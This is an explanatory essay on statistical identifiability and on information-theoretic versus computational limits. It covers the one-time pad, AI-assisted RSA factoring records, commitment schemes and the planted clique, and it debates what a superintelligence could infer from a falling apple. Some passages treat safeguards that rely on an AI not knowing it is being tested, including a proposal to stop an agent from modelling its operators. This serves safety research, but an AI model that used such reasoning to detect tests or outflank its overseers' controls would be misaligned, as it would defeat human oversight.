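# What no intelligence could infer from given data, and which AI safety claims can rest on it

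## What does it mean that data cannot settle a question?

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would reveal it. If two different answers would have produced the same data, no amount of that data will show which one is true, however intelligent the person or machine analysing it. Economists have worked on this problem since at least the 1930s. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) credits the term to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 distinguished the problem from the uncertainty caused by small samples, which more observations would reduce.

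The distinction matters for AI safety because some proposed safeguards depend on an AI not knowing something, such as whether it is being tested or what its developers left out of its training data. If the AI doesn't know because a calculation is too hard, a more capable system may work it out, but more capability doesn't help if the data would be the same whichever answer is true. A safety claim is capability-independent if it stays true however intelligent the AI is, provided its stated assumptions hold. Most of the difficulty is in showing that those assumptions hold.

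### The basic picture

A hidden quantity is a fact that an observer wants to learn but does not see directly. The observer may be a person, a program or an AI. Each possible value of the quantity gives the data a distribution, which assigns a probability to every dataset that might turn up. The observer sees data from one of these distributions and must infer the value. The quantity is identifiable if different values always give different distributions, and underdetermined if at least two values fit the data equally well.

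The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but the person could have bought one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. This is called partial identification, where the data rule out some answers but leave a set of others. Hearing the total again would not narrow that set, but new information, such as the weight of the bag, might.

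Often only part of a hidden quantity is identifiable. An observer who learns only that a number's square is 4 knows the number's size but not its sign. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) allows for this by defining identifiability for individual features of the hidden quantity. Two values are observationally equivalent if they give the same distribution of data, and a feature is identifiable if it is always the same for observationally equivalent values. In the example, 2 and −2 are observationally equivalent and have the same size but different signs, so size is identifiable and sign is not.

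### Two answers that predict the same data

An observer's prior is the probabilities the observer gives to the possible answers before seeing the data, and the posterior is the probabilities afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. For two answers A and B, and data x:

P(A given x) / P(B given x) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(x given A) / P(x given B)]

The posterior odds of A against B equal the prior odds multiplied by a ratio that compares how strongly each answer predicted the data. If A and B give every possible x the same probability, that ratio is always 1, and the data leave the odds unchanged. Each further batch of data also multiplies the odds by 1, so an observer who starts at 3 to 1 in favour of A stays at 3 to 1 however many batches arrive. The data may rule out other answers, which can make A and B both much more probable, but the odds between them stay the same.

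### Two answers that predict nearly the same data

Two answers to a question rarely predict exactly the same data unless someone has engineered it. More often their predictions differ slightly, and the useful question is how much an observer could infer from the difference.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the probability distribution of the data differs between two possible answers to a question. It is the largest difference between the two answers in the probability of any event that the data might satisfy. TV ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap.

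TV puts a ceiling on guessing. Suppose the truth is either world 0 or world 1, with even prior odds. Any fixed method of guessing comes down to a set S of possible datasets: the observer guesses world 1 if the data fall in S, and world 0 otherwise. Write P₁(S) and P₀(S) for the probability of landing in S in each world. The observer is right with probability

½ × P₁(S) + ½ × [1 − P₀(S)] = ½ + ½ × [P₁(S) − P₀(S)].

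The last bracket is the difference between the probabilities of the same event in the two worlds, so it cannot exceed TV. Therefore no method can guess right with probability greater than (1 + TV)/2. A method that makes random choices is a mixture of fixed methods, so it does no better than the best of them. A method achieves a success rate of exactly (1 + TV)/2 when S consists of the datasets that are more probable in world 1 than in world 0.

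This derivation does not depend on how the observer chooses S or how long the choice takes. The two-world bound is therefore an information-theoretic guarantee, which means it limits what an observer can infer even with unlimited computing power.

For example, a noisy channel might carry a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and flip it 45% of the time. A 1 arrives with probability 55% if the bit was 1 and 45% if it was 0, so TV is 0.10 and the best possible success rate is 55%. The best method is to guess the value that arrives. If the same bit is sent 100 times with independent flips, the best method is a majority vote, which is right about 84% of the time. The table gives the best achievable success rate for this channel and two noisier ones.

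| Independent looks | 45% flips | 49% flips | 50% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 84% | 58% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 74% | 50% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 98% | 50% |

Noise of 45% or 49% only delays the answer, because the bit is identifiable and evidence accumulates with each look. Such noise limits what an observer can infer only when the number of looks is limited. At 50% the two distributions are identical, so more looks don't help. The number of looks needed grows with the inverse square of the channel's distance from 50%, so at 49.9% flips an observer needs about 250,000 looks to be right 84% of the time.

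The looks also have to be independent. If the channel decides once whether to flip and then repeats the result 100 times, the observer has one look and 99 copies of it, and stays at 55%. *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) describes a version of this that is easy to miss. Suppose a set of measurements follows a bell curve and every pair has the same correlation. A shared error could cause this, such as a badly set scale that shifts every reading by the same amount. The correlation is identifiable by the textbook definition, since different correlations give different distributions for the whole dataset. But one dataset contains only one draw of the shared error, so it looks just like a set of independent measurements around a slightly different average. More readings from the same scale do not help. The "unlimited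 data" in the definition of identifiability therefore has to mean unlimited independent repetitions, which an observer may be unable to get.

### Why more computation does not add information

The same limit applies whether an observer copies the received bit or performs any other operation on the data. The data-processing inequality states that if a conclusion depends on the hidden quantity only through the data, it contains no more information about that quantity than the data does.

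For TV the proof is short. Suppose a program turns the data into an output. Any event about the output, such as "the program prints yes", is also an event about the data, that the dataset is one for which the program prints yes. Its probability therefore differs between the two worlds by at most the TV between their data distributions. Random steps in the program don't change this bound, because the random bits are drawn the same way in both worlds.

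Information theory has a parallel result. One look through the 45% channel carries about 0.007 bits of information about the hidden bit, but settling its value would take 1 bit. No analysis, however clever, can extract more information from that look.

Intelligence is still useful within this limit. Extracting the information in a dataset may take a great deal of work, and a capable observer may extract nearly all of it where a weaker one extracts far less. The inequality also applies only to what a program derives from the data, not to relevant facts it already contains from elsewhere, and a large AI model contains a great many such facts.

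### What each limit depends on

Such a limit always depends on the data the observer can obtain, the hypotheses that count as possible, and the prior. Changing any of these can remove the limit or make it matter little in practice.

Whether a question can be settled depends most obviously on what kind of data is collected. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) concerns when data gathered under one observation protocol determine the value of a different protocol. It points out that if two models give the same distribution under the protocol in use, more sampling under that protocol cannot distinguish them. A different protocol might do so immediately. Basse and Bojinov work through a case in which an observer knows the distribution of each of two quantities but never sees the two together. For example, one survey might measure people's heights and another might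 measure other people's blood pressures. If the two quantities jointly follow a bell curve, every correlation short of a perfect one fits the surveys equally well. Even two separate surveys of the whole country would not change that, but measuring both quantities in the same few hundred people would give a decent estimate of the correlation.

The data the observer can reach also include side information, which is anything the observer knows from other sources. Data that are useless alone can settle a question when combined with it. For example, a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, becomes readable to anyone who has the key. Someone relying on an observer's ignorance therefore has to show that the two worlds look alike in everything the observer can reach, which is much harder than showing it for one dataset.

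Restricting the hypotheses can settle a question that the data leave open. A number whose square is 4 could be 2 or −2, but an observer who may assume that it is positive can identify it as 2. Basse and Bojinov treat assumptions in general as restrictions on the set of possibilities, and their main example is missing data. Suppose a survey puts a yes-or-no question to 1,000 people, 800 reply, and 480 of those say yes. The other 200 might all have said no or all have said yes, so the true share of yes lies anywhere from 48% to 68%. A larger survey with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide. If the observer assumes that people's answers have nothing to do with whether they reply, the range narrows to exactly 60%. But any set of replies is compatible with that assumption, so the replies cannot refute it. The added precision comes entirely from the assumption, and if it is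 false, the observer will be confident in a wrong estimate.

The bound of (1 + TV)/2 assumes even prior odds. If the hidden bit is 1 nine times in ten, an observer who ignores the 45% channel and always guesses 1 is right 90% of the time. A single look would not change the guess, since seeing a 0 only lowers the odds in favor of 1 from 9:1 to about 7.4:1. In general, if the likelier answer has prior probability p, the success rate cannot exceed p + (1 − p) × TV. The data contribute only the second term, so when TV is 0 they contribute nothing, but the observer may still be right nearly always. Showing that the data cannot settle a question therefore does not show that the observer has no idea of the answer. A safety argument that relies on the observer's ignorance must also address the prior, including whether a general preference for simpler explanations could supply one.

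Philosophers of science have argued over similar limits since 1906, when the French physicist Pierre Duhem raised two difficulties about testing theories. An experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about instruments and other things, so a failed prediction shows that something is wrong but not what. Refuting every known rival doesn't prove a theory either, because, as *Underdetermination in Science* recounts, Duhem held that physicists can never be sure they have thought of every hypothesis. In 1951 W. V. O. Quine extended the point about shared assumptions from physics to all knowledge, and argued that a person can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes transient underdetermination, by the evidence available so far, from permanent underdetermination,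 by all possible evidence. Convincing permanent cases are scarce. In the best-known one, from Bas van Fraassen, Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied that theories which look equivalent today may turn out to make different predictions when new instruments extend what people can observe. The limits that statisticians prove fall between the two categories, because they are permanent for the kind of data in the proof but last only until the observer gets another kind.

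## How does a limit on information differ from a limit on computing power?

The two-world bound in the last section holds even for an observer with unlimited computing power. Most encryption on the internet offers only a computational guarantee, meaning a limit on inference that holds only while some calculation takes too long to finish. An eavesdropper can record enough data to determine the whole conversation, but nobody can do the necessary calculation in a useful time. Two ciphers illustrate the difference, and in 2026 AI systems helped reduce the computation needed to attack one of them.

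### A cipher that leaves every message possible

The one-time pad encrypts a message of 0s and 1s with a random key of the same length. The sender compares each message bit with the matching key bit and writes 0 if they are equal or 1 if they differ, an operation called XOR. With the message 101 and the key 011, the encrypted message, or ciphertext, is 110. The recipient applies XOR to the ciphertext and the same key to recover 101.

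Suppose an eavesdropper sees 110. All eight three-bit messages fit it, each with exactly one key:

| Message | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key that gives 110 | 110 | 111 | 100 | 101 | 010 | 011 | 000 | 001 |

The sender chose the key at random, so each key had probability 1/8, and each message would have produced 110 with probability 1/8. The ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1 for every pair of messages, and the eavesdropper's posterior equals the prior. The same argument holds for every ciphertext and every message length. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the proof in 1949 and called the property perfect secrecy. A faster computer could list the eight messages sooner, but the list would give no reason to prefer one message over another.

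Perfect secrecy covers only the content. The eavesdropper still learns that someone sent a message, when, and how long it was.

Shannon also proved what this secrecy costs. Take any ciphertext that might turn up. Every message must remain possible, so each message needs at least one key that turns it into that ciphertext. Two messages can't share such a key, because the recipient could not tell which one the sender meant. There must therefore be at least as many keys as messages. When some messages or keys are likelier than others, the rule is that the key must be at least as uncertain as the message. Write H for entropy, which measures average uncertainty in bits, and M, K and C for the message, key and ciphertext:

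H(M) = H(M given C) ≤ H(M and K given C) = H(K given C) ≤ H(K)

The first step follows from perfect secrecy. The second holds because a pair is at least as uncertain as either member, and the third because the key and ciphertext together determine the message. The last holds because seeing the ciphertext can't raise the average uncertainty about the key.

A gigabyte of messages therefore takes a gigabyte of key, which the two parties must share in secret beforehand and use only once. If the sender uses the same three key bits for two three-bit messages, the XOR of the two ciphertexts equals the XOR of the two messages, which leaves only 8 of the 64 possible pairs of messages. Soviet suppliers duplicated some pads during the Second World War, and American codebreakers later read at least parts of about 3,000 messages.

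Most ciphers in everyday use encrypt a long message with a short key, commonly 128 bits. English text on a computer typically takes 8 bits per character but carries only about 1.5 bits of uncertainty, so each encrypted character supplies roughly 6.5 bits of evidence about the key. After about 20 characters, probably only one key gives readable English. From then on, an eavesdropper has enough information to identify the message but needs the computing power to search 2¹²⁸ keys.

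### A public key that determines the private key

RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, lets strangers send secrets without sharing a key first. The recipient picks two prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product N together with a number e. In a toy version, the primes are 3 and 11, so N is 33, and e is 3. To encrypt the number 4, a sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a private power d, here 7, divides by 33 and gets back 4 as the remainder.

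Anyone who knows the primes can easily find d. The product (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20, and d is the number below 20 that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by e and divided by 20. Here d is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. Since 33 has only one pair of prime factors, the public key determines the primes, and the primes determine d. The private key is therefore identifiable from the public key alone. By the data-processing inequality, factoring N adds no information.

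McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, tried this on 512-bit keys from E-Certify, a Canadian company that vouched for the identity of websites. The keys shipped with Netscape's browser in March 1999. McPherrin extracted the public keys from an archived copy of the browser and factored them with free software on a desktop computer. This gave the primes needed to rebuild the private keys.

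Larger numbers take far more work to factor. The public record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. It was then broken twice in 16 days, as Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The computing figures below come from the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026).

| Size | Date | Who | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | February 2020 | Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues | about 2,700 processor core-years |
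| 862 bits | September 3, 2026 | Eric Lu of Cognition | about 13.5 GPU-years |
| 896 bits | September 19, 2026 | Stephen Weis of Anthropic | about 30 GPU-years |

Both 2026 records relied on AI coding agents. Lu used Cognition's Devin, and Weis used Anthropic's Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude helped adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips (GPUs) and that the run took ten days. The records came from better engineering rather than new mathematics. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints both primes, so anyone can check the result with one multiplication.

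*Is RSA broken?* gives order-of-magnitude extrapolations for longer keys. A 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, or some 900 GPU-years, which is about five months on 2,048 GPUs. The 2,048-bit keys now in general use would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit number, or roughly a trillion GPU-years. These estimates assume that the attacker uses the best published factoring method, but nobody has proved that no better one exists.

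An attacker may not need the private key to forge an RSA signature. Bruce Schneier's blog page *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (2026) describes researchers who did this for a 1,024-bit key in 1,380 core-years, though their attack works only on signatures that lack the usual padding. Then in November, DeepMind's agents and the cryptographers working with them lowered the cost of both forging 1,024-bit signatures and factoring the keys, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Keys of 2,048 bits remained secure.

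More serious news followed on December 5, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name any algorithm. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. After receiving a briefing, Prince told people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for public keys. Anthropic and OpenAI see no immediate threat to the public. They say the weaknesses "have always existed", so the protection was weaker than its users believed.

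A computational guarantee can also fail retroactively. In the advisory that Tsai quotes, the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. But a recording of correctly used one-time pad traffic from 1950 is still useless to an eavesdropper.

The recommended replacements for RSA, known as post-quantum cryptography, also depend on calculations that take a great deal of computing power, though different ones. In November Anthropic reported a new attack on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind several of the new standards. According to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, the attack needs a large quantum computer and, at current key sizes, vastly more computation than the attacks already known.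 But the attack also means that enlarging the keys in one way would add much less security than cryptographers had believed. CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, preferably combined with schemes based on different mathematics.

The evidence for this kind of security is mostly failed attacks. That is good evidence when many able people have tried, but it covers only the attackers so far. A safety claim is therefore not capability-independent if it depends on an AI being unable to factor a number or do any other calculation that takes a great deal of computing power.

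### Guarantees that need no hard calculation

Perfect secrecy is one of several cryptographic guarantees that hold against unlimited computing power. Another protects messages from forgery. Edgar Gilbert, Jessie MacWilliams and Neil Sloane studied schemes of this type in 1974. In a small example, the sender and recipient share two secret random numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 100. To send the number m, the sender attaches a tag equal to the remainder when a × m + b is divided by 101. With a = 17 and b = 42, the message 5 gets the tag 26.

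A forger who intercepts this and wants to send 6 instead needs the tag 26 + a, minus 101 if the sum is over 100. For each of the 101 possible values of a, exactly one value of b fits what the forger has seen. All values of a are therefore still equally likely, and so are all 101 tags for the message 6. The forger has a 1 in 101 chance of choosing the right tag, however powerful the forger's computer is. Because 101 is prime, the same argument applies to every other replacement message. With a prime near 2¹²⁷ in place of 101, the chance falls below 1 in 10³⁸.

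The guarantee covers one message per key. If the sender also tags the message 6 with the same key, the tag is 43, and the forger can subtract 26 from 43 to find a. The recipient must also limit failed attempts, since each failure rules out one value of a, so a forger with 101 tries would be certain to succeed.

Hidden randomness can also protect a weak observer questioning a much stronger one. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson gave the standard example in the 1980s. A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one can turn it into the other. A prover with unlimited computing power claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. A verifier with an ordinary computer wants to check this without trusting the prover.

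The verifier privately flips a coin to choose one of the graphs, renames its nodes at random, and sends the result to the prover, who must say which graph it came from. If the claim is true, the shuffled graph matches only one of the originals, and the prover can always answer correctly. If the claim is false, both originals give the same distribution of shuffled graphs, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 0 and the prover can only guess. A cheating prover passes one round with probability 1/2 and 20 rounds with probability 1 in 1,048,576.

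This protection would hold even if someone discovered a fast way to compare graphs. It does require that the coin flips stay private and that the flips and shuffles are properly random. A prover who could infer each flip from the verifier's response time, or predict the random number generator's output, would pass every round with a false claim.

Some pairs of guarantees cannot both hold against parties with unlimited computing power. In a commitment scheme, which works like a sealed envelope, a sender fixes a bit now and reveals it later. The scheme is hiding if the receiver can't learn the bit early, and binding if the sender can't reveal a different bit from the one they fixed. If the two parties only exchange messages with each other, no scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding.

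To see why, suppose the hiding is perfect, so that commitments to 0 have the same distribution as commitments to 1. Then for any commitment to 0, some choice of random numbers would have produced the same commitment to 1. A sender with unlimited computing power can find those numbers and claim to have used them. Conversely, if the binding is perfect, each commitment can be opened in only one way, and a receiver with unlimited computing power can try every possible opening until one fits.

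A scheme that Torben Pedersen published in 1991 is perfectly hiding. In a toy version, the sender commits to a bit by picking a random number r from 0 to 10, computing 3ʳ, doubling it if the bit is 1, and sending the remainder after dividing by 23. Committing to 0 with r = 4 gives 81, which leaves 12. Committing to 1 with r = 8 gives 13,122, which also leaves 12. The sender can therefore open 12 as either bit by revealing the matching r. In the real scheme the numbers are hundreds of digits long, and only the computation needed to find the second r prevents the sender from switching bits.

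Allowing slightly imperfect hiding barely limits cheating by a sender with unlimited computing power. Suppose the total variation distance between commitments to 0 and commitments to 1 is 0.01. Then there is at most a 1% chance that a commitment to 0 could not also be a commitment to 1, so the sender can commit to 0 and later open that commitment as 1 at least 99% of the time.

The designer must therefore decide which party might have the greater computing power. A laboratory might publish a commitment to the answers of a secret test, so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody changed them. If capable AI models may read that commitment, it should be perfectly hiding. The laboratory would want perfect binding instead if a capable AI were committing to a prediction. A trusted third party who keeps the bit in a safe can provide both properties, but both then depend on that party.

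### A hidden group that the data reveal only to a long search

The gap between information and computation also appears in problems that don't involve secrecy. A clique is a group of nodes in a graph that are all linked to each other. Suppose we start with a million nodes and flip a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to link them. We then choose some of the nodes at random and add every missing link between them. An observer sees the finished graph and must find this planted clique.

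The largest clique that occurs by chance in a random graph of this size usually has about 33 nodes. If a clique of 40 is planted, the chance that the graph contains a second clique of that size is less than 1 in 10,000, so an observer who could check every group of 40 nodes would almost certainly find the planted one. There are about 10¹⁹² such groups. Better algorithms skip most of them, but the time they need still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of nodes.

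Fast methods look for a statistical trace instead. The simplest method is to count each node's links. An ordinary node has about 500,000 links, with a typical variation of 500 either way. Belonging to a planted clique of 1,000 adds about 500 links, as much as the typical variation, and methods that combine evidence from the whole graph can identify the members. In a clique of 40, each member gains only about 20 links, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation. The known fast methods need a clique of around the square root of the number of nodes, which is 1,000 here.

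A fast method here means a polynomial-time one, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (September 2026) notes that decades of effort have produced no such method for cliques that are small compared with the square root of the number of vertices. The evidence for the conjecture that none exists comes from studies of particular families of methods, such as random local search and several kinds of algebraic relaxation, all of which fail below that size. A method outside those families might still succeed. Researchers have nevertheless relied on the conjecture, showing that if it holds, many other statistical problems are also hard.

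In 2026, OpenAI refuted another long-standing premise of this type, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. CIRG mentions that the refutation has already led to attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time. It does not disprove the planted clique conjecture, because searches much faster than exponential were already known for that problem and are still not polynomial.

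### What an answer to P versus NP would settle

The central open question about the gap between checking and solving is whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time method can solve. NP is the class for which such a method can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer. Factoring is in NP when phrased as a series of questions about whether N has a factor below some number, since one division checks a proposed factor. If P equals NP, every problem that is easy to check in this sense is also easy to solve.

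Quanta Magazine still described the question of whether P equals NP as open on December 3, 2026. In November, Eisele writes, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Specialists disagree about how much closer this and other recent results bring an answer for P and NP. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin wrote on November 25 that a proof that they differ now feels "not far". Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, also believes that they differ but does not expect a proof in his lifetime, whether by a person or a machine.

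A proof that P equals NP would undermine RSA and every other public-key system in principle. It might not in practice, because a polynomial-time method can still be far too slow to use (America 2.0, *Has RSA encryption been broken?*, 2026).

A proof that P and NP differ would not by itself show that ciphers are hard to break. America 2.0 also notes that nobody has shown factoring to be among the hardest problems in NP, so it could be easy even if P and NP differ. P versus NP also concerns the worst cases of a problem, while a cipher needs nearly all of its randomly chosen keys to be hard to break. The one-time pad, the authentication tags and the graph protocol would keep their guarantees whether or not P equals NP.

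### Rationing the results of computations

TsviBT (2016), in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, considers a way designers might deliberately keep an agent ignorant of something it lacks the time to work out. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what a reasoner knows. Someone who has an RSA public key but cannot factor it is logically uncertain about the private key.

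TsviBT imagines a predictor that assigns probabilities to the outputs of computations, given a list of known outputs. One computation is informative about another if adding its output to the list changes the predictor's probabilities for the other. The essay illustrates this with XOR, the operation used in the one-time pad. Let X and Y be two difficult, unrelated computations that each output 0 or 1, and let Z be their XOR. At first the predictor gives each of the three a 50% chance of being 1.

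Now the predictor learns that Y is 1. If X and Y were independent fair coins, as in the one-time pad, this would give it no information about Z. But X is the result of a computation, and the predictor can now work only on X, with all the effort it would have divided between X and Y. If X is 1, the predictor may raise its probability for the true value of Z from 50% to 80%. TsviBT counts this as a real gain in information about Z, although there is none under ordinary information theory.

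The safety proposal is to limit such gains. Suppose the designers don't want the agent to be able to model some computation X, such as a detailed simulation of its operators. They let the agent learn the results of other useful computations only as long as the predictor stays very uncertain about X. They would then hope that any agent with limited computing power stays uncertain about X too.

TsviBT does not think this works, and several of the problems the essay lists for logical information in general apply here. An agent can learn about X from ordinary observation, such as seeing the output of another computer running a related calculation, so restricting only computed results would miss some of what it learns. The measure also depends on which predictor the designers choose. A predictor that can compute X has no uncertainty left to measure, while a weak one may miss connections that a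 more capable agent would use.

A longer list of permitted results also takes the predictor more time to process, even if every result on it is irrelevant to X. With enough time, the predictor can compute X itself, and the designers can no longer tell whether the list helped. TsviBT suspects that cleverly preparing the list in advance might avoid this, but calls the problem serious and concludes that designers should probably sidestep questions of this kind.

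## How much could a very capable mind infer from very little data?

Few real datasets hide information as completely as a one-time pad hides a message. A photograph of an apple contains traces of the lamp, the lens and the planet's gravity, and a more capable observer can detect more of them. Writers on AI have disagreed since 2008 about how much such an observer could infer.

### Three frames of a falling apple

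The dispute began with Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In it, a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140 sees stars brighten and dim in a pattern, one bit per second, for about a month and a half. The 4.2 million bits form a picture from another universe, and more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. By studying each one for a decade, people work out much of that universe's physics, and they later outwit its inhabitants, who think far more slowly. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "under direct consideration" by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

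Yudkowsky accepts that data limit inference. On average, one more bit cannot rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose hypotheses with total probability p predict that the next bit is 1, and the rest predict 0. The observer sees a 1 with probability p, which rules out 1 − p, or a 0 with probability 1 − p, which rules out p. The expected amount ruled out is 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½. But 30 halvings are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion, and a webcam frame can contain millions of bits. Yudkowsky also grants that a bit gives no information about anything it is uncorrelated with across the worlds the observer considers possible. The disagreement is therefore about how much information the frames give about the law of gravity.

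In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal considers what an AI could learn from each frame of a video of a falling apple, assuming it has unlimited mathematical ability and can decode the image file. One frame rules out every world that could not have produced it, though infinitely many remain. If the apple turns slightly before the second frame, points near the middle of its image move further than points near the edge, and marks disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame lets the AI compare two movements and notice that the apple is speeding up. A few more make constant acceleration very probable, and after that each frame mostly repeats the others.

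None of this reveals why the apple accelerates. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture. The attraction between two apples falling side by side is too weak to see, so their fall looks like evidence against his explanation. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the attraction is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, enough to move each apple about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (The post gives a distance about ten times smaller because it doesn't divide by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in 1798, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very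 sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

Even an AI that guessed that the Earth attracts falling objects could not tell how the attraction depends on distance. Over a one-metre fall, the Earth's pull changes by about one part in three million, far too little for a webcam to show. Choosing between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity is harder still. Physicists did it using a small drift in Mercury's orbit and a 1.75-arcsecond bending of starlight near the Sun.

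The spaceship explanation also bears on Yudkowsky's side of the argument. In general relativity, no experiment inside a small enough room can distinguish gravity from steady acceleration, and Einstein started from that idea. A powerful mind might well think of general relativity from the fact that all apples fall alike, but that fact would not be evidence for the theory over Newton's, which predicts the same fall.

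The post ends by revealing that its pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity. An AI that deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been right about the real world but wrong about the program that drew them.

### What a preference for simplicity adds

Many theories fit three frames, so an observer who prefers one theory must rely on a prior. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data. A program L bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ, the chance of producing it with L coin flips. The method discards every program whose output contradicts the data and predicts the next bit from the weighted predictions of the rest.

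This method would learn very fast. If a program of L bits generates the data, the method gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2⁻ᴸ, however long the sequence is. Whenever it gives the bit that actually comes next a probability below ½, the probability of the sequence so far falls by more than half, so this can happen at most L times. If the program is one kilobyte long, the method makes at most about 8,000 of these poor predictions. Real systems could only approximate the method, because no program can determine in general whether another program will produce more output.

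The guarantee covers only predictions, and nothing in the mathematics shows that the shortest program is the true one. If two programs give the same output and one is 10 bits shorter, the shorter one stays 1,024 times as probable as the other, however much data arrives.

The ratio also depends on the programming language. Suppose that in one language Newton's theory takes 200 bits and Einstein's takes 230, which makes Newton's about a billion times as probable at the start. In a language with curved geometry built in, Einstein's might take 190 and Newton's 210, which makes Einstein's about a million times as probable. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the language lengthens the shortest version of any theory by at most a fixed number of bits. Data that distinguish the theories will eventually outweigh that difference, but three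 frames of an apple may not be enough. The same problem arises for anyone who uses a simplicity prior to infer human values.

Much of the dispute about the apple comes from confusing three things: having a hypothesis, favouring it, and knowing that it is true. Solomonoff induction includes every computable theory as a hypothesis before the first frame arrives. An observer can favour general relativity only with evidence or a prior that ranks it above its rivals, and can know that it is true only with data that the rivals would not have produced. As titotal remarks, a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equations without having deduced them. Yudkowsky claims that general relativity would be a hypothesis worth the AI's attention, which is a little more than having the hypothesis and much less than knowing that it is true.

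### Kilobytes of law and megabytes of picture

Some commenters on titotal's post objected that it treated a superintelligence more like a clever physicist than like Solomonoff's ideal observer. One estimated that general relativity takes less than a kilobyte to write down, while images contain a couple of megabytes. An ideal observer could infer a light source from the shadows, relative sizes from the apple's movement, and three-dimensional space from similarities between neighbouring pixels. Most real pictures of a falling apple also include a background, which offers more clues.

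Another commenter replied that stating the laws of physics takes relatively few bits. A program that reproduces the frames must also specify that there is a camera, that it is taking a picture, and that this is happening on an Earth-sized planet with apples. Under Solomonoff's prior, each of those bits lowers the program's probability as much as a bit that states the laws. The most probable programs might therefore combine more complicated laws with a simpler route from the laws to the pixels. The commenter who had made the kilobyte estimate guessed that a megabyte might be enough to specify the route and that a gigabyte of video would plausibly be enough to infer the physics, but nobody in the exchange measured either quantity.

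The size of the image file is a poor guide to how much a mind could infer from it. An extra kilobyte of physics makes a program more probable only if it shortens the rest of the program by more than a kilobyte. Most of a photograph's bits record details such as the spots on the apple and the noise in the sensor, which a program has to list whichever law of gravity it uses. General relativity would barely shorten a program that describes only an apple falling at a constant rate. Physics might shorten the program more for a long video of a forest under a night sky, because the same few laws would help to explain the moving stars, the shadows and the swaying branches.

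The commenters also disagreed about whether general relativity is complicated, with each side in effect choosing a different language for describing it. One argued that it may be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind fluent in curved geometry, and that it looks longer only to people who treat flat space as needing no description. In reply, titotal pointed out that Einstein had to account for Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, which an AI with three pictures would not have to do.

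A real AI is unlikely to have so little data, as titotal acknowledges. Even a model trained only on text from before 1915 would have Maxwell's equations and the observations of Mercury.

### Errors that grow with every bounce

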